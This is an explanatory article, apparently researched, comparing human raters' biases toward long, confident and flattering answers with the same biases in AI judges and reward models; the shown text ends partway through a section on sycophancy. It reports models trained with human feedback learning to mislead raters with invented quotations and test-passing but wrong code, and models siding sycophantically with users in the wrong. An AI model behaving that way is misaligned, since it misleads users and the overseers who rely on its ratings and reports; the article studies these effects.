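# Human raters' susceptibility to length, confidence and flattery as a parity test for AI judges

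## What is the parity test, and what is it meant to decide?

An AI judge is a model that scores or compares the answers of other AI systems. Developers use AI judges to rank models and to provide feedback for training new ones. These judges can favour an answer because it is long, sounds confident or flatters the user, which has little to do with its quality. People who rate AI answers, whether for pay or by clicking on the better of two replies in a chat window, lean towards the same features. Some people infer from the AI judges' biases that the judges do not understand human values. Under the parity test, anyone who draws this conclusion must apply the same standard to human raters.

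### How a rating becomes a training signal

A human rater (a paid annotator, a crowdworker or an ordinary user) reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A developer collects many such choices, known as preference data, and uses them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. The reward model scores both answers, and the logistic function converts the difference, r(chosen) − r(rejected), into a probability that the rater would choose as they did. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns higher probabilities to the choices raters made.

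The developer then trains another model, the policy, on the reward model's scores. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. An optional penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. No person needs to look at the answers at this stage. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

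Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often have a general language model compare answers instead. This model, called a prompted judge, is given the question, both answers and plain-language instructions. Saito and colleagues told theirs to act as an impartial judge, explain its view and then choose one answer or declare a tie. They put the cost at around $0.05 a comparison, against about $0.75 for three minutes of a person's time at $15 an hour. *Your LLM judge may be biased*, a post on the Alignment Forum, adds that AI judges are easier to standardise because a researcher can hold the model and instructions fixed, and it grants that people also make systematic errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) points out that models that stand in for human preferences are now used both to score answers during training and to evaluate finished systems. The term "AI judge" covers both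 reward models and prompted judges.

In a hypothetical comparison, a user asks how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge. One answer, "About a week," is correct. The other praises the user for taking food safety seriously, spends a paragraph on how cold slows bacteria, and then states confidently but wrongly that the eggs will keep for three weeks. A rater who doesn't know the figure and is hurrying through forty more pairs may well choose the longer answer, because the extra paragraph suggests effort and the confidence suggests knowledge. Praise works best when the rater is also the user, because the rater is then the person being praised.

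Length bias is a tendency to prefer a longer answer when its content does not justify the preference. Confidence bias is a tendency to believe or prefer an answer because it sounds sure. Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising the user when the facts do not warrant it. A judge that has either bias or rewards sycophancy has an exploitable error, meaning a predictable mistake that an answer can be written to trigger, raising its score without making it better.

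Preference data record which answer a rater chose but not why. The egg comparison is recorded as one more case where the long answer won, and training pushes the reward model towards whatever set that answer apart. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, made the general point that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a model that learns to predict their ratings accurately must learn to predict the errors too. Two writers examine his argument in the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. An exploitable error in a reward model may therefore be a sign that it has learned its raters well, so the error doesn't prove that the model has learned nothing about people.

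### Three claims that cannot all be true

The argument under test is that AI judges do not understand human values, because they can be exploited with padding, bluster or flattery, and nothing that understood human values would fall for these.

Researchers already draw a similar inference about mathematics. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied reward models that score solutions to maths problems. Deleting the problem statement generally changed the scores less than deleting steps of the solution. In one experiment, a small reward model picked the best of 16 solutions written by a larger maths model. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.5% with the problem in view and 66.1% without it, against 64.4% with no selection at all. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models rely mainly on learned reasoning patterns rather than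 explicit comprehension of the problem. Their data also allow a milder reading, because putting random numbers into the problem disturbed the scores more than removing it did, which could not happen if the models simply ignored the problem. *SteerRM* (2026), a paper on removing such biases, draws a similar conclusion about style. It cites a benchmark on which many reward models score close to chance once style no longer favours the right answer, and takes this to show that they rely on stylistic cues.

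Carried over to values, the inference runs into people. The parity test sets out the difficulty as three claims:

- (1) A judge with exploitable errors does not understand human values.
- (2) Human raters have exploitable errors.
- (3) Human raters understand human values.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. Since (1) is about every judge, one person who understands values despite having an exploitable error is enough to make it false, even if most raters are not easily swayed.

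The case for (3) is mostly common sense. The training loop also depends on it, because there would be little point in learning from the choices of people who had no grasp of what people value. Published work supports (2). *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that length systematically confounds human preference judgements and that annotators systematically reward sycophantic answers. Saito and colleagues found a preference for longer answers in a public set of human ratings. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ironing out the squiggles* suspects more broadly that people's own way of applying their values may have adversarial examples, meaning inputs that someone could build to provoke a wrong response.

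The most direct response is to reject (1) and accept that a judge can have predictable weaknesses and still understand. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) defends the underlying idea that failure on a task does not always show a missing ability. In the usual terms, a judge's performance on a given occasion can fall short of its competence.

Someone who would rather keep (1) can reject (3) and say that raters do not understand human values. This is consistent, but raters are ordinary people, so it is hard to say this only of them. It also considerably weakens the original complaint, because if "understanding" is so demanding that hardly anyone has it, an AI judge that lacks it is like nearly everyone else in that respect.

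Disputing (2) means arguing that what looks like error in people is sound judgement. Long answers are often better, and Saito and colleagues say that a preference for longer answers in GPT-4, the judge they used, does not by itself establish a bias, because those answers may have been more helpful. This is a fair defence, but anyone who uses it for the human raters has to check whether it also holds for the AI judges.

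The remaining option is to amend (1) so that exploitable errors count against understanding only when they come with some further feature that AI judges have and people lack. Perhaps people catch their mistakes when they have time to think and AI judges do not, or perhaps the errors have different causes. It may also matter that a policy in training can exploit a reward model's errors until the score climbs while real quality stalls, an effect called overoptimisation. Whatever the difference is, it has to bear on understanding. An AI judge's mistakes do more damage than one tired rater's, which is a good reason to distrust the judge but doesn't show that it understands less.

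A softer version of (1) treats exploitable errors only as evidence against understanding. The strict contradiction then disappears, and parity means giving equal errors equal weight, which need not lead to equal conclusions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts out 99% sure that a person understands human values and 50% sure that an AI judge does, and that a judge without understanding is five times as likely to show length bias as one with it. After seeing length bias in both, their confidence falls to about 95% for the person and about 17% for the AI judge. They gave the error the same weight in both cases, so the results differ only because of their prior beliefs about people and machines. Anyone defending the unequal verdict then has to explain where those beliefs came from.

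Rejecting (1) shows only that a biased AI judge may understand human values, not that it does. The same severe length bias may appear in a nurse who understands a great deal but is rating medical answers at the end of a night shift, and in a few lines of code that pick the answer with more words and understand nothing. The case that an AI judge understands human values therefore has to rest on evidence other than its bias.

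### What would count as understanding values

Value understanding here means the ability to tell what people value, to apply it to new cases and to explain why. According to Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, most recent philosophical work on the closely related notion of moral understanding takes it to be a grasp of why a moral claim is true. Alison Hills describes it as a set of abilities: giving and following moral explanations and drawing moral conclusions. Paulina Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, replies that this account is too narrow, partly because it cannot explain why first-hand experience matters to moral understanding. If Sliwa is right about experience, someone who wants to amend (1) could propose first-hand experience as the relevant difference. They would still need to argue that it is necessary, and that a vast record of other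 people's experience cannot substitute for it.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *ValueDCG*, turned the idea into a measurement. They hold that understanding a value takes both "know what" and "know why". For "know what", a model labels whether a short text expresses a given value. For "know why", it explains the label, rewrites the text to express the opposite value, and rebuts a rival interpretation. The final figure is the gap between the two scores. A large gap can expose a model that gives plausible reasons for values it fails to recognise. A small gap is harder to interpret, because a model that is poor at both tasks also gets one. GPT-4o marked the explanations, so the test itself depends on an AI judge, though its marks broadly matched those of ten human annotators.

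The useful signs of understanding in a judge of answers are practical. It should judge unfamiliar cases well, for instance by telling when a grieving user needs a plain fact and when the fact can wait. Its reasons for one verdict should be consistent with its other verdicts. It should also notice its own mistakes. On learning that the eggs keep for only a week, a judge with some understanding would withdraw its verdict and identify the confident tone as what misled it. These abilities are different from agreement with the raters. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 research papers, found that most do not define values and use preferences in their place. The rater who preferred the three-week answer was wrong about eggs, and it would be odd to conclude from that preference that the rater values bad advice.

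Passing such checks would still not be proof. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, warn that matching human judgements may be an inadequate test of moral competence, and Haas, Bridgers and colleagues describe a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without genuine understanding. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) says that a system might meet the essay's own criteria without understanding. In the Stanford course notes *Moral evaluations*, one participant raises the question of parity by asking whether anyone could prove moral competence in humans if they had to meet the standard that researchers set for language models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises a similar worry about grammar, that investigators may discount people's slips but count the same slips against a machine.

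### Understanding and caring

People can understand what others value without caring about it, as swindlers do, and much of the argument over AI and human values concerns this difference. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average human, and that it was unreasonable to demand better than human judgement. He put it to Nate Soares of MIRI that if ordinary humans cannot pick out what is worth pursuing, then either nobody can or only extraordinary people can. Soares answered that sufficiently careful humans can do it by indirect means. Barnett's use of human judgement as the standard is similar in spirit to the parity test, although the dispute was about specifying values for a powerful AI, not about biased judges.

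Barnett said explicitly that none of this showed that GPT-4 cares about human values. Yudkowsky's reply relied on the same distinction between what an AI can predict about people and what it prefers. In the dialogue on biased ratings, one writer guesses that an AI would organise some of its thinking around a roughly human concept of happiness, but that its planning would not aim at happiness.

The parity test measures only understanding, because an exploitable error is a fault of judgement and is weak evidence about motive. A rater who cares a great deal about the users may still be fooled by the padding in the egg answer and recommend the three-week eggs, while an indifferent rater may spot the padding at once.

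## Do human raters favour long and confident answers and miss the errors in them?

Votes alone can't establish claim (2), that human raters have exploitable errors, because a longer answer may also be a better one. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change an answer's length or tone but not its correctness. Researchers can also show people answers known to be wrong and count how many they accept.

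Most of these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and the models that wrote the answers, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are long out of date. The results are therefore poor evidence of what AI systems can do now, but this section is about how people read the answers. That has probably changed less, although a few more years of using chatbots may have made readers warier or more trusting.

### Longer explanations for the same answers

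When an AI system explains its answer, a reader who doesn't know the subject has to guess from the explanation whether the answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. The 301 participants, native English speakers living in the United States, each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some participants saw exam-style multiple-choice questions and others saw trivia.

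For 179 of these people, the researchers varied the explanations. They had the model generate a statement that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, with a long explanation, a short one or none, making nine versions. The median long explanation was 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the median short one was 24 to 34. The statement of confidence alone was about nine words. Each question appeared about equally often in all nine versions, so long explanations were no more likely to accompany correct answers.

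People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short explanations more than the bare statement. Steyvers and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 25 for the first difference and above 100 for the second. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit no difference, and anything above 10 counts as strong evidence. It does not measure how large the difference is.

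Long explanations, with up to a hundred words of reasoning, raised participants' confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. For a right answer and a wrong answer picked at random, the chance that a participant had put more confidence in the right one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, where 0.5 is guessing. The Bayes factor for that gap is 0.23, which is moderate evidence of no difference.

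Confident wording also had a strong effect, with Bayes factors above 100 at each step from "not sure" to "sure". This is harder to call a bias, because someone who says "I'm not sure" is usually giving useful information that a sensible listener takes into account. A further analysis supports this. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers were fairly informative, scoring between 0.75 and 0.78 on the measure just described, compared with about 0.6 for people reading the ordinary explanations. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the stated certainty happened to match the model's internal probability, people separated right answers from wrong ones better than they had with ordinary explanations. Relying on stated confidence therefore helps people when it reflects what the model knows, but leaves them open to exploitation when a model can sound sure without knowing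 the answer.

The participants had little else to base their judgments on. Those given multiple-choice questions also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Participants earned $8 at a rate of about $12 an hour, which implies about 40 minutes for 40 questions and the instructions. So the result is about people judging fairly quickly on questions beyond their knowledge. It may not apply to a chemist checking a chemistry answer, but it applies fairly well to someone who asks a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer.

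### Assertive wording and missed errors

The confidence heuristic is psychologists' term for the habit of trusting whoever sounds sure. In a 2004 experiment by Paul Price and Eric Stone, people compared two imaginary financial advisers who forecast whether stocks would rise. They tended to prefer the more confident adviser, although the other adviser's stated probabilities matched the outcomes better.

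In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) looked for the same habit in people who rate AI text. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. An instruction hidden from the raters told the model to sound authoritative, to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic, or to use complex or childishly simple language. One group of crowdworkers scored each output's overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked whether it contained particular kinds of error, and a third rated its assertiveness and complexity. Together they made 7,200 annotations of 1,500 outputs, including quality checks.

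Telling a model to sound confident might change how often it is wrong, as well as how it sounds. To account for this, Hosking and his co-authors checked 300 of the examples themselves and used their own verdicts as an estimate of the truth, though they acknowledge that they are not strictly unbiased. Compared with those verdicts, the crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, with more missed in assertive text and fewer in cautious text.

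Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, while the authors found fewer. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong, but their doubtful tone made them look less accurate. Complex language did not make answers look more accurate. Crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, although the authors counted fewer in the complex ones.

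Answers that raters found more assertive also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). For complexity, the correlation was 0.53. Hosking and colleagues leave the direction open, since an answer may seem assertive because it is good. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than the comparison of error counts, where the hidden instruction set the tone of each answer before raters read it.

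Carelessness doesn't explain much of this. Hosking and colleagues slipped in answers that belonged to a different question, and raters scored them below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. But raters also marked the misplaced answers as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, although neither depends on the question asked. The researchers suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer's quality and let it influence the rest of their judgements. If so, raters check an answer less carefully when it makes a good first impression. In 900 further outputs, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

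### Votes in public arenas

Laboratory tasks can exaggerate an effect that hardly matters in ordinary use. Votes on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, can help check for this. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks models by these votes. LMSYS, the research group that founded the site, tried to separate style from substance in *Does style matter?* (2024).

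The ranking gives every model a strength score and predicts votes from the difference between two scores, as a reward model does. LMSYS added terms for style to this prediction. For length, they divided the difference between the two answers' lengths by the sum, so 40 tokens (word fragments) against 20 counts as a much larger gap than 520 against 500. They rescaled the result and used the regression to estimate how strongly it predicted votes. They did the same for lists, headers and bold text.

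In August 2024 the weights were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. Between two equally strong models, a length advantage of one standard deviation (a typical-sized gap) raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. The same advantage in lists raises it to just under 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain lists and some of the effect of length was counted as an effect of lists. The full adjustment moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th, but did not change the top model.

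Arena has revised its methods several times since. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added the number of emojis and the emotional tone of an answer to the list of style features. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site went back to an unadjusted ranking for answers that draw on web search in August 2025, after finding that style worked differently in them. In May 2026 it corrected for two further biases in votes that it had begun to collect during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the earlier replies in the conversation. Favouring the left-hand answer is hard to defend as good judgement, so it is clearer evidence of error than favouring a longer one.

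The largest recent analysis uses votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes in French across 116 models. When they analysed all the measured features together, an answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3% better odds of winning, and one with more bold text had 11.0% better odds. These figures are not directly comparable with LMSYS's because the scales differ. In an even match, 8.3% better odds means winning 52% of the time. Such small effects add up over many votes, and adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 models by ten places or more. The side of the screen on which an answer appeared made no difference in this arena.

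Neither arena can show that voters are making a mistake. LMSYS points out that a worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Two findings by Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that some of the preference is reasonable. Extra length improved an answer's odds by 44.6% per standard deviation when the answers were short but by only 6.3% when they were already long, roughly as one would expect if voters want a complete answer and don't care about length beyond that. Removing the influence of formatting also failed to bring the ranking closer to models' scores on seven tests that involve no votes, as it should have if formatting only misled voters. Agreement was slightly lower on all seven, though no single difference was clear enough to rule out chance.

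Other recent studies also find that people favour longer answers, but they differ on how much. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) reports that an answer about 2.7 times as long as its rival wins 13.9 percentage points more often. People gave no detectable credit to answers that took longer to appear for their length, which is some evidence against the idea that they like long answers because length looks like effort. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had the strongest link with people's ratings of any feature examined: 5.56 more points for each standard deviation, against 1.93 for lists and headings. The study's survey of what people value in an answer had not asked about length. A smaller link of 1.84 points remained when both answers came from the same model, so the effect isn't only that better models write more. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), however, found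 that the answers people chose were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected, and that length alone could not distinguish the two.

So the field evidence supports a modest version of claim (2). People favour long and well-formatted answers, often by a few percentage points, and an unknown part of that preference is sensible. The proof that part of it is error comes from the experiments with fixed or checked answers.

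### Three minutes a question

Paid raters usually work under time pressure, and a hurried rater might miss errors they would otherwise catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters a strict time limit and counted the errors they missed.

In the reading task, 35 people recruited through the freelance site Upwork answered questions about long stories. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. For each question, they had the story, two possible answers, and a model's argument for the answer it chose. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program solved a problem, and could write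 and run tests. The researchers drew 250 questions for each task.

The raters judged outputs from a model before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model against a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another against one built from Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, raters in a pilot study had usually written two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest existing tests.

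Training barely changed how often the model was right, but it raised human approval of the model's answers by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted as correct, rose steeply, and so did the share of all verdicts that were wrong.

| Task and training signal | False positive rate, before and after | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
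|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

When choosing between two answers, people in one of the reading conditions were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing, even though they had the story in front of them.

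Between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the condition, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The raters did not put in less effort either. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

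The raters' comments help explain what fooled them. Both versions of the model invented evidence, but the untrained model's was sometimes nonsensical, and it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model argued consistently and supported its answer with made-up quotations and statistics. Its programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on running tests instead. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but would typically have failed the rater's first test.

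### What the critique leaves standing

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this work but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and that this has already happened in commercial systems. But they object that the experiment was designed in a way that led the model to mislead people.

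When they read the code, they found that it cut the stories off so early during training that, by their estimate, 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough text to settle the question. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but none of the story, so it could reward only an argument that sounded good. Since the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, the policy had little to learn except persuasion. In their re-run of the original set-up, the policy gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

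They then repaired the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the full stories, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. The accuracy of the policy's answers rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%.

Another run used the newer model but kept the old cropped stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the damaging pattern, in which the reward model's score rises while accuracy falls, had already disappeared. This does not fit well with their summary, which blames the pattern entirely on the missing text. The choice of model or the reasoning step must have contributed. They did not test the other reading condition, which had the same faults. For programming, they found that about 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the limit and that a cap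 on output length may have encouraged dense code, but they did not run a repaired version.

Wen and colleagues replied that missing information was part of the design, because people with little time can't check a long text either. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll are right that the original paper didn't mention this and presented its set-up as ordinary practice. The jump from 41.0% to 65.1% is poor evidence of what well-built training does to a model.

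The human study remains fairly good evidence about people. Its critics did not rerun it, and the faults they found explain why the answers were misleading, not how many of them the raters accepted. The raters also had the story. The figures from before the reinforcement learning are the most useful here, because the policy had not yet learned to persuade. Even then, experienced readers with money at stake accepted more than two in five of the wrong answers, and programmers who could run the code accepted nearly three in ten of the wrong programs. Those figures are enough to support claim (2). The rise after training also shows that answers can be shaped so that people miss their errors more often, whatever shaped them in this case.

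### Is time the cause?

The three-minute time limit may explain the raters' mistakes. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which take about 15 minutes to read, so nobody could read one properly in the time allowed. The answer key came from groups of three to five people who had read the stories without a time limit, so people with enough time can evidently find the right answers, at least when they pool their verdicts.

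That comparison is suggestive but inexact, because the people behind the answer key were answering the questions themselves, with no model arguing for the wrong side. Wen and colleagues had no group that judged the same outputs without a time limit, so there is no way to tell how many of the errors came from haste, the difficulty of the questions or the persuasiveness of the arguments. In the programming task, raters spent slightly more time and ran a few more tests when their verdicts were worse, because the trained model's programs were good at passing the kind of test that people write. More time on the same kind of check might not have caught the errors.

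In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to decide, with no time limit, whether claims drawn from Wikipedia were true. The claims were all hard because they came from a game in which people write statements meant to fool others. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation, ten relevant Wikipedia passages, or both.

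The explanations helped on average, raising accuracy from 59% to 74%. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who saw the same claims with no help. Many readers said that the explanation looked convincing, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic. They spent about a minute on each claim whether the explanation was right or wrong. They had no deadline and chose this pace themselves, though paid raters may still hurry to get to the next claim.

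Si and colleagues also compared time with accuracy and found almost no correlation across the whole experiment (0.099). Among people who saw only ChatGPT's explanation, the correlation was −0.539, so longer deliberation went with worse verdicts. In the other groups it ranged from −0.180 to 0.148. These correlations don't show what effect extra time has, because people spend longer on the claims they find hardest and get those wrong more often. That could hide a real benefit or make time look harmful when it isn't. To find out, researchers would have to assign time at random, giving some raters three minutes and others thirty to judge the same answers. Neither Si's team nor Wen's did this.

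Time pressure may well explain raters' errors in the reading task, where three minutes was plainly too short. It explains the fact-checkers' errors less well. Those who had both ChatGPT's explanation and the Wikipedia passages took 2.7 minutes per claim, nearly three times as long as those who had only the explanation, and most said they relied on the passages. When ChatGPT was wrong, the slower group still reached the right verdict only 43% of the time, compared with 35% for the faster group, a difference small enough to be chance.

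## Do human raters reward agreement and flattery?

An answer that agrees with the user may be right. If a user says that hard-boiled eggs keep for a week in the fridge, a good answer agrees, and a rater who prefers it to one that quibbles has made no mistake. Agreeing would be sycophantic if the user had said three weeks. Similarly, some essays deserve praise. As with length, votes alone therefore can't show that raters made an error. Someone also has to check whether the agreement was deserved, which many studies of sycophancy have not done.

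It also matters whether the rater is the user, because a paid annotator reading a stranger's conversation gains nothing from the stranger being right.

### Early evidence from preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters preferred agreement in HH-RLHF, a set of preference data that the AI company Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. Each feature scored +1, 0 or −1. A regression then weighted the features to estimate the probability that the rater chose the first answer. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

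No single feature moved the probability by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, and truthfulness helped too. Because the regression included truthfulness, the weight on agreement roughly controls for it, but GPT-4 judged the truthfulness and may have missed errors. The agreement feature also combined beliefs with preferences, so it could count responses that aren't flattery, such as a recipe that respects a user's vegetarianism.

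In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gathered 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, according to the probability the model Claude 2 assigned to each being true. For each misconception they prepared one answer that corrected the user and explained why, and another that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing answer as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers then compared each pair without internet access.

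People mostly chose the truthful answer, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model used to train Claude 2 also usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the false answer 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, the model preferred the false answer 95% of the time, although length bias may account for part of that.

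The false answers in this experiment agreed with an imaginary user's misconceptions, which the crowdworkers did not share. The experiment therefore shows that persuasive falsehoods can fool people who don't know the subject, much as in the reading and fact-checking tasks of the previous section. It provides little evidence about how people respond to answers that agree with their own views.

### When the rater is the person being flattered

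Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether people reward agreement and flattery in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 AI models endorse what users have done or plan to do. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than people did. The researchers also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

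Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effect on users. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts taken from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. The forum's community had judged them to be in the wrong, but nobody told them this. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with an AI system that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour.

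In all three experiments, participants rated the reply that took their side as better, by 0.46 to 0.90 points on a seven-point scale. They also trusted its source more and were more willing to return to it. A developer that trains on ratings like these would push its model towards taking the user's side. OpenAI had already withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic.

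The agreeable replies also made participants more convinced that they were in the right, by about one point in the live chats and up to two in the imagined conflicts, and less willing to apologise or make amends. It therefore matters that the rater is the person being flattered, because an answer that persuades someone that they behaved well changes the belief they would use to judge the answer. An answer about eggs doesn't change the facts about eggs, which the rater could in principle look up. Many participants described the sycophantic systems as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

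The difference in rated quality was smallest when the conflict was real, but the designs differ too much to conclude that having a personal stake has no effect. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, so some of the agreement may have been deserved. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of error because outsiders had already judged the behaviour to be wrong.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the study's human baseline in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. According to Simanaitis (2026), who quotes the exchange in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng argued that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people treat each other in real life, where they are probably sycophantic too. In their published response, the researchers concede that the right human baseline depends on the role people expect an AI system to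 play. They had chosen outsiders with no stake in the conflict, and they report similar results with crowdworkers. They say it is an open question whether friends would be closer to the AI systems or further from them. Meng's objection mainly concerns how much more sycophantic AI models are than people, and it largely doesn't affect the experiments on ratings. It is still a reminder that how much support an answer should give depends partly on what the user came for.

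One of the experiments also varied whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI system. They rated replies higher when they believed a person had written them, but taking their side raised the ratings in both cases. In a 1997 experiment by B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass, 41 people played a guessing game with a computer that commented on their performance. The researchers told some players that the computer's praise was sincere and others that it had nothing to do with how well they had played. Players who knew the praise was meaningless responded much like those who believed it. They still felt better, and rated the computer more highly, than players who got neutral feedback. *Why we believe chatbots* describes a common explanation, that people apply the social habits they use with each other to computers that behave in human-like ways.

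Flattery may sway people even when they recognise the motive behind it. In 2010 Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta had people read a shop's leaflet that complimented their sense of fashion. Readers discounted the compliment when they gave a considered opinion of the shop, but their more automatic reactions were more favourable.

### Sorting deserved agreement from undeserved

Experiments like these show that flattery can sway people, but not how often it determines the ratings developers collect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked whether the agreement in three large sets of real preference data was deserved.

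They built a grader from a language model, which makes it a prompted judge in the sense used here. The grader first gives each claim in the user's message one of seven validity labels, which include "valid", "invalid", and labels for claims that are contested, rest on faith or values, or concern personal experience that nobody else can check. It also records how open the user seems to disagreement and how much harm a wrong response could do. It then scores the answer from 0, a strong challenge, to 6, explicit validation. A fixed set of rules combines these labels and flags "inappropriate agreement" when the answer fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Strongly challenging a valid claim counts as inappropriate pushback.

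In one of their examples, a user's landlord ignored black mould for six months, the user's daughter developed breathing problems, and the user now plans to wreck the landlord's ratings with fake reviews from several accounts. A good answer can sympathise and help the user warn other tenants, but it should not endorse the fake reviews. A grader that looked only for supportive language would miss the difference between this answer and one that endorsed them.

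Three of the researchers labelled 299 answers, and the grader agreed with their majority verdict on 275. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged an answer that the majority had passed, so it probably overstates how common the problem is. When the team repeated the grading with two other models, any two graders agreed on 71% to 78% of the flags, but on only 54% to 61% of the verdicts on which of two answers was more agreeable. Individual verdicts are therefore unreliable, but the overall direction was the same under all three graders, and random mistakes would tend to hide a real preference rather than create one.

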